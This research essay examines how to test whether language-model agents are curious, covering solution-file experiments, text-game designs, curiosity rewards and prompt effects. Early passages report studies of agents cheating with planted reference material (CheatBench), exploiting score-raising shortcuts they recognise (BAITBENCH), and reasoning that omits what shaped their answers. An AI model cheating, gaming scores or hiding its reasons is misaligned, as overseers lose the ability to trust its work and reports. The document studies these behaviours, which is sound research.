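Engländer and colleagues used a language model as a judge to check whether agents ignored the solution because they distrusted it. The judge reviewed each run in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution and left it alone. It read the agent's reasoning and actions for three turns after each sighting and chose one of five explanations. It never chose suspicion of a trap, for either model on any benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in its reasoning in 50.0% of these runs, mentioned it without any plan to investigate in 44.6%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9%. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps and went straight on to the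 phone app.

This makes open suspicion an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show what the silent agents were doing. A model's written reasoning can omit things that affect its choices. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model family. Those figures cover only hints that models followed, so they don't measure how often a model silently declines one. Another limitation of the agent study is that its judge, GLM-4.7, was one of the two models being judged, although the researchers checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct.

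A second test asked whether gpt-oss-120b could use a solution at all:

| What the agent received on Terminal-Bench | Interaction | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| solution.sh in its folder | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| The same, plus a request to reflect when it first saw the file | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| The solution written into its first reasoning step | – | 61.7% |
| The solution written into the task prompt | – | 76.3% |
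| An instruction to find and run solution.sh | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The agent solved 44.5% of the tasks when it was given no solution. It was clearly able to use a solution, and a general request to reflect made it open the solution file more often.

However, a solution in the prompt is easier to notice, and also easier to justify using because the user supplied it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the model learned to resolve conflicting instructions by ranking their sources, with the user above tool output. The agent receives a file's contents as tool output, so moving the solution into the prompt may have given it more authority as well as making it easier to notice. A cleaner test would leave the file where it was and tell the agent that it may use anything it finds.

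The prompts on all three benchmarks told the agent to complete the task "all by yourself". In context, this meant without asking the user for help, but a model could take it as a reason to avoid a ready-made answer, so permission may well have mattered.

Some newer agents are very sensitive to such wording. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents assignments that implied they should do their own work, and in most categories planted a clue to reference material. Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. When the researchers added "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work", GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 47.4% to 4.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. The instruction presumably didn't make Astra less curious, so a low interaction rate can reflect honesty, at least in models that respond to the instruction.

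Phan and colleagues also found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came across fewer clues than newer agents and acted on fewer of those they found. Engländer and colleagues tested models of the same generation, so the low rates they report may understate how often current agents would open the file.

### Useful finds and curious ones

A complete solution is the most useful information an agent can find for doing its task, so a high interaction rate would show that the agent is alert to useful information, which it can be without being curious.

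In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein when it came across a log that gave the location of a colleague's designs. It carried on with its own work and opened the colleague's file only after a checker had rejected seven of its attempts. An agent that was curious about the file would probably have opened it sooner. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Prasad, Anto and colleagues planted shortcuts in data that raised an agent's visible score without improving its real predictions. Seven agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and most of the agents usually recognised the problem while doing so.

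Agents may also read something because they wrongly expect it to help. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, gave five models puzzles in which reading a certain record could make success impossible. Four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, still read it in 28% to 72% of attempts. In their replies, the two Claude models mostly described the record as a way to work out what to do.

We can learn more from a low interaction rate, provided that the agent knows it may use the solution. An agent that ignores something odd and valuable seems unlikely to investigate something odd and worthless. That still needs a separate test, because Engländer and colleagues never gave their agents anything odd and useless.

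### A clock that runs backwards

A text game can keep the two stages without making the investigation useful or raising a suspicion of cheating. Suppose an agent has to cross a parlour twice on an errand. On the first visit, the room description mentions a barometer and a wall clock that shows ten past four. On the second, the clock shows four o'clock and its hands are moving backwards. Examining the clock doesn't help with the errand or earn points, and nobody could object to it.

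The design follows Stahl and Feigenson's experiment with infants, described in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*. Eleven-month-olds watched an object behave impossibly, for example by disappearing behind one screen and reappearing from behind another. They then explored that object more than infants did after a matched but possible event.

The matching is difficult because an impossible event also looks different from an ordinary one. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that infants may look longer because of those visual differences alone. Some runs of the game should therefore have an ordinary clock, mentioned at the same point in the room description and in text of the same length. Other runs should have a clock that someone has repainted since the first visit, which is a possible change. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tests a program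 that predicts video with a similar pair of changes, in which an object either changes colour or jumps to a random place.

*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* points out that an unexpected change can make behaviour more varied without directing it at anything, and gives the example of rats whose choices become more random. The barometer is also there to detect this, since an agent that reacts this way would examine it more often too.

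The score is the share of runs in which the agent inspects the clock within five turns of seeing the second description. Examining the clock, looking behind it and asking a character about it would all count. An invented agent might produce these results:

| Clock on the second visit | Inspected the clock | Inspected the barometer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 40 runs | 8 of 40 runs |
| Repainted | 12 of 40 runs | 8 of 40 runs |
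| Running backwards | 22 of 40 runs | 9 of 40 runs |

The agent inspects the backward clock 30 percentage points more often than the ordinary one. It inspects the repainted clock 5 points more often than the ordinary one, which leaves 25 points for the impossibility. With 40 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for that 25-point difference runs from about 4 to 46 points, so a serious study would need more runs. The agent inspects the barometer about equally often in every version, so the extra inspections are specific to the clock.

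If the agent ignores the backward clock, the researcher needs to know whether it could recognise the oddity. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave models descriptions of scans that contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases when told to assess the nodule in detail, and in nearly all cases when told to report everything significant. Shin also cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla in it.

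As with the optional letter, a researcher can copy trial runs and ask the copies, just after the second description, to list anything unusual. If the copies rarely mention the clock, the description needs rewriting before the real test. The researcher should ask the same question about the ordinary clock, because some models report oddities that aren't there. In Shin's image tests, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the trials that contained none.

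The agent may also treat the clock as a puzzle, since strange objects in adventure games often are puzzles. The second visit should therefore come after the agent has finished the errand, with at least five commands remaining.

A door that was absent on the agent's last visit needs a different control: an equally new door that the game has explained, for example by having a carpenter mention earlier that he would cut a doorway there. Comparing it with an old door would confuse surprise with novelty, because the new one leads somewhere the agent hasn't been. Going through either door could be ordinary exploration, so only examining the door or asking about it should count as investigation. The scaffold also has to keep that earlier visit in the agent's history, or the agent will have no reason to find the door surprising.

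## Whether the agent acts in order to learn

An agent that stops to examine a backward clock has reacted to a surprise, but it may have no interest in how the clock works. Researchers who build artificial agents have had to separate reacting to surprise from seeking to learn, because a program needs an exact formula for what it should seek. Their formulas suggest a stricter test of curiosity, in which a curious agent in a text game should choose the commands from which it will learn the most and stop when there is nothing left to learn.

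### Rewarding surprise

The oldest approach rewards an agent for whatever it fails to predict. The agent has a model that gives a probability to every possible reply to a command. Once the reply arrives, the reward is

surprise = −log₂ p(reply)

A reply that the model predicted with certainty earns 0 bits, one with a predicted probability of 1/2 earns 1 bit, and one with a predicted probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits. As the model learns what a room contains, its replies become less surprising, and the agent earns more by going somewhere else.

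In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on this kind of reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The networks never received the score but still outscored a random player in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the method. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, they learned to avoid losing because losing brought back the familiar full wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often reward players for reaching new things, which is another reason not to infer curiosity from a score.

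The approach breaks down when something never becomes predictable. A television that shows random channels always surprises the agent, so the agent can keep earning rewards by watching it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. To test it, Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agents an extra action that changed the channel. The agents learned to reach the goal far more slowly with the television there, though some still learned to reach it consistently in long runs.

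One defence is to make the agent ignore whatever it cannot affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails when the agent holds the remote control. A slot machine poses the same problem, because its symbols change only when the player pulls the lever.

### Rewarding improvement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding prediction errors, also proposed a repair in 1991, which was to reward the agent for getting better at predicting:

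learning progress = log₂ q(reply) − log₂ p(reply)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the reply before learning from it, and q is the probability it assigns to the same reply afterwards. Pure noise yields nothing in the long run, because seeing one random symbol doesn't help the model predict the next.

Information gain is a closely related measure. It compares the agent's beliefs about how the game works before and after the reply:

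information gain = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) ÷ p(h)]

The sum runs over every hypothesis h that the agent considers possible, such as each possible combination of a lock.

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an ideal learner, expected surprise equals expected information gain plus the randomness that would remain even if the learner knew exactly how the game worked. In a game without chance, no such randomness exists, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking information. A test meant to distinguish them must therefore include something random.

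*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares two versions of Schmidhuber's reward in a grid world where half the squares are learnable and the other half show new random patterns on every visit. After 35,000 steps with the first version, the model's average error on the learnable squares was 7.11, about as high as a perfect model's error on the random ones (7.07). With the second version, the average error on the learnable squares was 2.94.

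### A slot machine beside a lock

Suppose a room contains a slot machine and a lock. Each pull of the slot machine shows one of eight symbols, and the player already knows that all eight are equally likely. The lock has a dial with eight positions, one of which is correct, and after each attempt the player learns whether the correct position is higher than the one just tried. A sensible player starts at 4 and halves the possibilities each time.

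| Attempt | Slot machine: surprise | Slot machine: information gain | Lock: surprise | Lock: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 bits | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 3 bits | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 onwards | 3 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise never stops pulling the lever, while one that seeks information tries the lock three times and then has no reason to use either device.

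A few early pulls of the lever are no evidence against curiosity, because a player who doesn't know the machine's odds has a good reason to try it. If the player starts out treating every possible set of odds as equally likely, it gives the first symbol that comes up a probability of 1/8 before the pull and 2/9 after it, so its learning progress is 0.83 bits. After 80 pulls in which each symbol has come up ten times, one more pull adds only 0.11 bits.

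The information gain from that first pull is only 0.52 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in experiments like this one, where one trial doesn't affect the next, learning progress overstates the expected information gain, but the excess disappears with experience.

People seem to follow something like learning progress. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence that people use it when they choose freely among activities, which would help them avoid wasting effort on unlearnable ones. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), people could move between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. They were more likely to stay while they were learning faster. When they left, expected progress and the novelty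 of the next environment both influenced their choice. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds guessing where cartoon characters would hide.

### Two dials in a text game

In a text game, the names of these devices would spoil the test. A model is trained on text in which slot machines are random and locks in adventure games hide treasure, so it might choose the lock without having learned anything from either device.

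A better version puts two identical dials on a workbench, each with positions 1 to 8. Turning either dial produces the reply "stiff" or "loose". One dial is stiff at every position below a hidden number and loose at the rest. The other dial's reply is random. Neither dial opens anything, and the researcher swaps them between runs. The agent finds the dials after completing its errand, when its score can no longer change and it has 40 commands left. It may turn the dials, wait or stop.

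A curious agent should try both dials and give up on the random one fairly soon. Five turns to the same position would give five matching replies only 6% of the time, so an agent that repeats a position will quickly notice the inconsistency. It should keep turning the other dial until it can predict the reply at every position, then leave that one too. An agent that seeks surprise would end up at the random dial, and one that picks dials at random would divide its turns about equally throughout.

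To find out when the agent has learned how a dial works, the researcher can copy the run before each turn and ask the copy for the probability of "stiff" at each of the eight positions. The answers also help explain why an agent never leaves the random dial. If its copies give 50% every time, the agent treats the replies as random and stays anyway. If they give 90%, it has probably inferred a pattern that isn't there and is still trying to learn.

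A third dial, whose hidden number the game reveals in advance, would test whether the agent tends to turn dials even when it has nothing to learn from them. If the agent turns this dial as often as the unsolved one, it isn't choosing between them based on what it can learn.

The researcher could also change the hidden number after the agent has worked it out. The agent's predictions would get worse, and a formula that rewards only improvement would discourage it just when there was something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* for counting the size of the change in prediction accuracy, whether it rises or falls. By that measure, a curious agent should return to the dial when it notices that the number has changed.

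### Four requirements for a curious system

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, base their objection to calling current language-model agents curious on this tradition. During a run, a model's weights stay fixed, so raising the temperature or generating many candidate answers varies what it produces but teaches it nothing about the game. In their view, a curious system must meet four requirements:

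- The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the run because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions where it expects its predictions to improve.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at once.

A fifth requirement applies to open-ended research, where the system must also choose what to investigate.

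In their example, two agents study a new material, and only the second counts as curious. The first thinks up varied hypotheses, tests them in any order and records the failures. The second keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts, and runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

The first requirement excludes training methods that reward a model for writing text to which it assigns low probability, because that reward concerns the model's own output rather than the world. The third requirement excludes agents such as Voyager, which plays *Minecraft* and builds a library of skills, because Voyager stores what worked but doesn't choose actions for what it might learn from them.

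### Running their four tests

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for each requirement. All four could use the dials.

In the prediction test, the agent predicts the result of an action before taking it and is scored against the game's response. Before the first turn, the agent should be right about half the time. Ordinary commands are less useful because any model can predict that "open door" will open an unlocked door.

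The test of updating compares two copies of the agent. One sees the results of five turns of the patterned dial, and the other sees five turns of an unrelated dial. Both then predict the replies at the remaining positions. If the copy that saw the patterned dial improves more, it learned from those turns, and prior knowledge of dials can't explain the difference.

To test whether the agent acts in order to learn, the researcher offers two actions of similar value to the task, such as turning an unsolved dial or a solved one. An agent that does so should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when the researcher switches off its internal reward for learning. A language model has no such switch, so the nearest substitute is to reveal the hidden number, which removes what there is to learn and changes nothing else. Battleday and colleagues did something similar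 when they told Gemini the rules, but Gemini also needed the rules to win.

The retention test clears the agent's context and has it make the eight predictions again. In one version the agent keeps its notes, and in the other it loses them too. An agent passes if its predictions stay accurate when it keeps the notes but not when it loses them.

Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests would not show how the predictions work inside the system. For a model whose workings nobody can inspect, they recommend saying that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" until someone runs the tests.

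### Does learning in the context window count?

The main objection is that language models already learn during a run. As the record grows, a model uses the game's earlier replies to predict later ones, though its weights don't change. For example, a model that has seen a dial turn from stiff to loose between 4 and 5 can predict the reply at 7.

Amayuelas and colleagues agree that such in-context learning can meet the requirements of prediction and updating. But they argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions for what it will learn, and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context. They add that no change to the prompt or sampling can fix either problem.

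Their argument about choosing actions is reasonable, but their own third test is needed to find out whether a particular model chooses informative actions. They also cite runs by Engländer and colleagues in which agents ignored solution files, but those runs tested whether agents used a discovery rather than whether the agents' predictions improved.

The requirement that an agent have memory beyond its context window is harder to defend. A whole text game often fits in the window, and deleting the log afterwards doesn't change why the agent turned a dial. A person who could no longer form lasting memories might still open a box to see what was inside. The requirement also makes curiosity depend on the scaffold, because adding a notes file could make a model count as curious even if it issued the same commands as before.

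Amayuelas and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how long an agent must retain what it learns. Their formal requirement is that improvements outlast the context window, but when they state their position, they ask only that the system retain what it learned "throughout the episode". An agent whose whole game fits in its context would meet the weaker condition.

Memory matters for long investigations. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the size of the context window limits how long an agent can keep accumulating progress, and that the improvement from each addition shrinks as the context fills. This is a good reason to want lasting memory in a research agent, but not to include memory in the definition of curiosity.

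The larger disagreement is over whether "curiosity" describes an agent's computation or its behaviour. Amayuelas and colleagues call their category "computational, not behavioral", so by their definition two agents with identical logs could differ in whether they are curious. Curiosity in the behavioural sense depends on how an agent's choices change when the researcher changes what there is to learn.

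Each definition covers some agents that the other excludes. An agent assigned to study a new material could meet all four of their requirements while only doing its job, so it would not be curious in the behavioural sense. An agent that reads useless diaries in every game for their contents would be curious in the behavioural sense, even if it forgot each one when the run ended.

### Systems built to seek learning

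Amayuelas and colleagues give WorldLLM as an example of a system that meets all four requirements. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) built WorldLLM to learn the rules of a small text game without any task or score. In the game, the player can water seeds to grow plants, then feed one grown plant to a small herbivore or two to a large one.

The system has three parts. A language model predicts the result of each action using a written list of hypotheses about the game. A second copy of the model proposes changes to the list and tends to keep the ones that make the observed results more probable. A separate explorer chooses the actions, and its reward depends on the first model's predictions.

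Before the system had any hypotheses, the correct result of watering a seed was never among the model's three most likely predictions. The improvement depended on how the explorer chose its actions:

| What the explorer seeks | Correct result of watering a seed in the top three |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 18% |
| Results that the model predicts badly | 74% |
| Results where the model's predictions change | 3% |
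| The same, averaged over types of event | 40% |

Seeking surprise worked best, the opposite of what one would expect from the noisy TV problem. Levy and colleagues explain that in this game, the more complex events also have longer descriptions and are harder to predict, so the explorer found the events worth learning about by seeking surprise. Learning progress was too noisy to measure one event at a time, and the explorer that used it spent most of its time walking between objects. Averaging over types of event helped, but the researchers had to define the types by hand.

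The hypotheses didn't transfer well. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the model's top-three accuracy on watering seeds fell back to zero, probably because many hypotheses were just examples of past events. The system also revises its list using only recent events, so it can lose what it learned earlier.

WorldLLM shows that a system can act in order to learn, but a small neural network chooses the actions, and it receives a symbolic description of the game rather than its text. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a language model would choose the same actions.

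Elmoznino and colleagues used *Mastermind* to test whether in-context learning could supply the reward for such an explorer. In this game, the player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. In a noisy version, the game replaced any peg of one "evil" colour with a random colour before scoring the guess. Players trained to seek surprise did worse than random guessers, while players trained on either of two measures of learning still did well.

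One of these measures, which could be useful for analysing logs, compares how well a model predicts the rest of the run with and without one particular observation. For example, a researcher could delete the reply to a single turn of a dial and measure how much worse the model predicts the later replies. If the predictions are no worse, the model probably learned little from that reply that it didn't also learn elsewhere.

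The measure is reliable in the dial game, *Mastermind* and other settings where one trial doesn't change the next. For games in general, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no finite reward built only from such predictions always equals information gain on average. For example, if a trapdoor drops the player into a random room, seeing which room it is helps to predict the next description but teaches the player nothing lasting about the trapdoor. The measure would still count this as learning. Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that large language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so their stated predictions need checking against what happens.

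### Quizzes before and after play

A simpler way to find out what an agent has learned is to give it the same quiz before and after a game. The game has to be unfamiliar because, as *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out, a model's training may already cover the rules of a familiar setting. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate new places, recipes and rules for their AgentOdyssey games, and discard any game whose quiz a model can answer too well before playing.

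In *Remnant*, GPT-5 answered 36.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before playing and 71.3% after 500 steps with its whole history in context. Without memory, its score fell from 33.9% to 32.2%. The improvement therefore came from what it could remember of the game, which is good evidence that a model can learn a lot within its context.

A high quiz score is weaker evidence of exploration, as the results for different amounts of memory show:

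| Past steps GPT-5 could see | Quiz score after play | Areas explored | Types of object collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 40.9% | 2 | 9 |
| 20 | 49.6% | 7 | 18 |
| All | 71.3% | 4 | 18 |

These are single runs, but the agent that could see only 20 steps of its history scored much lower than the one that could see all of it, even though it explored more areas. It had presumably forgotten much of what it found.

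Zhang and colleagues also gave the full-history agent the quiz every 100 steps. Its score rose until about step 300 and then levelled off, which they attribute to a lack of further exploration. By the end, the agent had still missed most of the areas and objects, and it had never used 5 of the 22 types of action, although its prompt listed all 22. Some areas may have been locked or dangerous, but the agent with less memory reached seven areas, so GPT-5 must have been able to get past the fourth.

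The flattening could come from a lack of curiosity or, equally, from difficulty with the quests. The human tester completed 9 of the 24 quest stages, while GPT-5 completed 3. The tester didn't take the quiz, so there is no human learning curve for comparison.

AgentOdyssey's scoring gives points for exploring areas, so an agent that knew this might explore for points rather than to learn. Neither the published prompt nor the sample observation mentions these points, so GPT-5 apparently wasn't exploring to earn them. A few smaller agents trained on these rewards during play, which makes their exploration harder to interpret.

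The results also complicate the case for requiring lasting memory, because the agent that learned most in these games kept everything in its context. A GPT-5 agent that stored its experience in an external database, which would survive a context reset, improved only from 32.2% to 48.7%. A small model that updated its weights while playing *Mark* finished 7 of the 17 stages, but its quiz score fell from 9.1% to 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training damaged its general language ability.

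A quiz can also account for what the agent had a chance to learn. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Task2Quiz, which gives agents tasks in 30 TextWorld games and then asks 1,967 questions about rooms, keys and objects. If an agent never entered the kitchen, for example, the program marks a question about the apple there as unanswerable.

Task success predicted quiz scores poorly. GPT-5.1 completed 68.8% of the tasks and scored 50.2% on the quiz, while Qwen3-32B completed 34.4% and scored 58.6%. The scoring may explain part of this, because it counts every question, and an agent that has seen little gets more questions whose correct answer is apparently that it can't know. An agent could therefore score well by exploring little and answering that it can't know.

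Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is a bigger problem than poor memory, because agents did worst on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked. GPT-5.1 scored 35.9% on these and 62.5% on questions about where things are. But if the agent never tried the box, the question should have been marked as unanswerable, so a wrong answer may mean that the agent guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know.

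The share of quiz questions for which the agent found the evidence measures exploration, while its accuracy on those questions mostly measures memory and reasoning. Reporting the two figures separately would avoid confusing them. For a study of curiosity, the quiz should also separate facts that helped with the task from facts that didn't, such as the contents of an optional diary. A copy of the agent with the same game history should take the quiz, so that the questions don't reveal the diary to the original.

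## Instructions, game habits and remembered walkthroughs

An agent that reads an optional diary may be curious, but it may also be obeying its prompt, copying what players of adventure games usually do, or following a route it remembers from training. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can leave the diary in place and change the prompt, the setting or the rest of the game.

### Exploring because the prompt says so

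A model trained to follow instructions can treat "explore freely" as a task rather than as permission. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measured how much such wording matters. Their Treasure Rooms are grids of rooms containing coloured doors and balls, which the model sees as a short text list. Each ball is worth between 1 and 10 points, and the agent learns a ball's value by picking it up. In each episode, the agent can take at most three balls and pass through only as many doors as it takes to reach the farthest room. It plays 20 episodes on the same map with a record of the earlier ones, so it can use some episodes to explore and others to collect points.

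A low score could mean that the agent never found the best balls, or that it found them and didn't collect them. To separate these, a program works out the best score that anyone could get from what the agent has seen so far:

exploration gap = best possible score − best score from what the agent has seen

exploitation gap = best score from what the agent has seen − actual score

The two gaps add up to the missing reward. In an example from Grams and colleagues, the best possible score is 15. An agent knows one route worth 9 points and takes it, so it misses 6 points, all of them from the exploration gap. In the next episode it tries an unfamiliar branch and scores only 3, but it discovers a route worth 12. Judged by score alone, the agent would seem to have got worse, because its missing reward has doubled to 12 points, but its exploration gap has halved to 3.

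The standard prompt was task-oriented, asking the agent to explore for information that might help it earn more. With this prompt, only three of the eleven models ended with clearly smaller exploration gaps than a random walker. On the largest grid, Grams and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the agent to exploit what it knew, and another that told it to explore anything new and didn't mention the task. The table shows the exploration gap and then the exploitation gap in the last episode, as fractions of the best possible score. The figures for the exploit prompt are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

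| Model | Told to exploit | Task-oriented | Told only to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
| Mistral Large | 0.34 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.21 |

Claude covered 24% of the grid when told to exploit, 55% with the task-oriented prompt and 87% when told only to explore. A random walker covered 56%, so changing the prompt alone moved Claude from far below chance to far above it. The prompts hardly changed Mistral 7B's behaviour, which Grams and colleagues attribute to the general limits of small models. The reasoning model o1-mini was also an exception, because its exploration gap was slightly smaller with the task-oriented prompt (0.04) than when it was told only to explore (0.06).

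Claude gave up 70% of the available points, but this is weak evidence of curiosity because a prompt had told it to explore. Giving up reward for information is usually good evidence that an agent values the information. The exploitation gap also includes blunders, and the random walker's gap was 0.55. The exploration gap ignores anything that can't affect the score, so an agent could read every irrelevant diary on the map without reducing it. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap sizes are out of date, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with newer models.

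### Less obvious requests

A prompt can encourage exploration without using the word. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, treated a remark that there were 80 letters as an instruction to read them all. A list of commands may have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues report that the small model Qwen3-8B scored 18% on TextWorld's cooking games with their minimal prompt, 32% when the prompt listed the general forms of command, and 39% when it listed every command that would work at each step. A full list like this would include "read diary" alongside the useful commands, and an agent might read the diary only because the command was listed.

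In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) gave models from late 2025 either a minimal prompt for *Zork I* or a longer one that drew on the game's manual, which tells players to read everything carefully and encourages them to experiment. The longer prompt didn't improve the scores. It may still have led the models to examine more objects, which a score wouldn't show. Any extra examining would be hard to attribute to curiosity, because the models could have been following the prompt.

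One control is to vary how strongly the prompt encourages exploration. In the weakest prompt, researchers tell the agent only that the program accepts one command per turn. In a slightly stronger one, they tell it that it may look around or not. In the next they invite it to explore freely, and in the strongest they order it to examine everything. As with Engländer and colleagues' solution files, the rate under the weakest prompt is the one that bears on curiosity, and the increase under stronger prompts shows the effect of the instructions.

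Agents also need permission to stop. Gerrits let the models reply "I give up" if they were completely stuck, and only Claude ever did. ChatGPT often continued through long series of similar commands that achieved nothing. But Gerrits also told the models in the same prompt not to give up easily, so ChatGPT may have persisted because it was following instructions. It would be better to tell the agent that it may stop at any time, for any reason, and that stopping will not affect how the run is judged.

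A neutral setting is hard to write. In Szeider (2025), *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, six models ran three times each with a memory store, an operator they could message and no task. The prompt told each agent that it could do what it wanted, but also described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it had to choose "what to explore". One agent running OpenAI's o3 then set itself the goal to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which nearly quotes its prompt.

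But the prompt can't explain why the models behaved differently, because they all received the same one. GPT-5 and o3 turned all their runs into projects, such as designing an algorithm, while Claude Opus 4.1 spent all of its runs on philosophical questions about its own nature. These look like tendencies of the models themselves, but three runs per model is very few. Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which tend to make repeated runs alike, although Grok 4 behaved differently in each of its runs at a temperature of zero.

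### Playing the part of an adventurer

If the prompt doesn't say what to do, the model can still infer it from the kind of text it is given. Transcripts and guides for adventure games often show players opening every box, and a model trained on them may continue the pattern.

ChatGPT gave this sort of reason when Tsai, Zhou and colleagues had it play *Zork I* for *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023). Offered four opening commands, it chose to open the mailbox because interacting with objects "is often necessary to progress in adventure games". That reason applies to any mailbox in any adventure game. All the models that Gerrits tested also opened the mailbox and read the leaflet inside, in case it helped them play.

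In the transcripts of Cui and colleagues, several Claude models released after Opus 4.6 often failed to stop after one command when they played in plain text. They went on to invent the game's replies and write further commands, then treated the invented events as real. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 478 of the 1,100 responses that the researchers checked. An "examine" command in the middle of such a passage is there because transcripts of adventure games continue that way, not because of anything the game displayed. Claude Opus 5.5 plays in plain text without this problem, but it could still be following the same habit one command at a time.

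Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* remarks that more powerful models are more methodical and examine more things. This is an impression from watching games rather than a count. If it is right, stronger models may be more curious, or they may have learned the genre's conventions better.

#### The same world as an office archive

The obvious control is to keep the game's structure and replace its adventure setting. The boathouse becomes an archive in which each room is a folder, each exit is a link between folders, and the diary under the tarpaulin is an old log in a subfolder. The number of items, the connections and the length of each text stay the same. If the agent reads the optional log about as often as it read the diary, adventure-game habits are not a good explanation for why it read the diary.

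A fall in the rate is harder to interpret, because office work has its own habits. Software agents learn to open only the files they need, and considerate office workers don't read a colleague's diary. The optional item should therefore be something nobody would mind the agent reading, such as a weather log, with the same contents in both versions.

#### An incurious narrator

Many prompts give the agent a character to play, and adventurers are supposed to be inquisitive. A researcher can give the character a different personality and see whether the behaviour changes.

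A useful template is *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which repeated classic psychology experiments on language models. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the material came from the textbook version or was invented, and whether a one-sentence personality description came first. One of the experiments was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which the real participant judges the length of some lines after several other people have all given the same wrong answer.

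With no personality description, gpt-oss-120b never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials with the textbook lines and 39.2% with invented strings of symbols. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt. The conformity of gpt-oss-120b therefore depended on the experiment being named, rather than on a general susceptibility to social pressure. Telling a model "You are playing a text adventure" could similarly prompt it to examine things.

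The personality sentence, which told Llama 3.3 70B that it was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony, also raised the model's conformity on the named textbook version from 0.4% to 46.2%. With invented material, conformity reached only 3.8%, which suggests that much of the effect depended on recalling the famous experiment. Bose points out that the sentence overlaps with the behaviour he was measuring, so the model may have been following an instruction rather than taking on a trait.

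An incurious narrator raises the same difficulty, because "You take no interest in your surroundings" is practically an order not to examine anything. It would be better to describe a courier with a bad cold on her last delivery of the day, and let the model decide what she would do. An agent that still reads the weather log isn't just acting out its role. But if it stops reading, it may only be playing the courier well, which tells us little about what it does without a role.

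### Remembering the game

An agent's memory of a game can make a measure of its curiosity too high or too low. An agent that follows a remembered walkthrough may visit dozens of rooms without trying to find anything out, and its high coverage will make it look curious. It may also walk past a closed drawer because it already knows what is inside, and then it will look less curious than it is.

In 2023, ChatGPT's memory of *Zork* was too poor to have much effect. Tsai and colleagues found that it could describe the game and name some of its locations and objects, but when they asked for the walkthrough, it made one up. In its version, the mailbox held a leaflet on the first visit and a brass lantern on the second.

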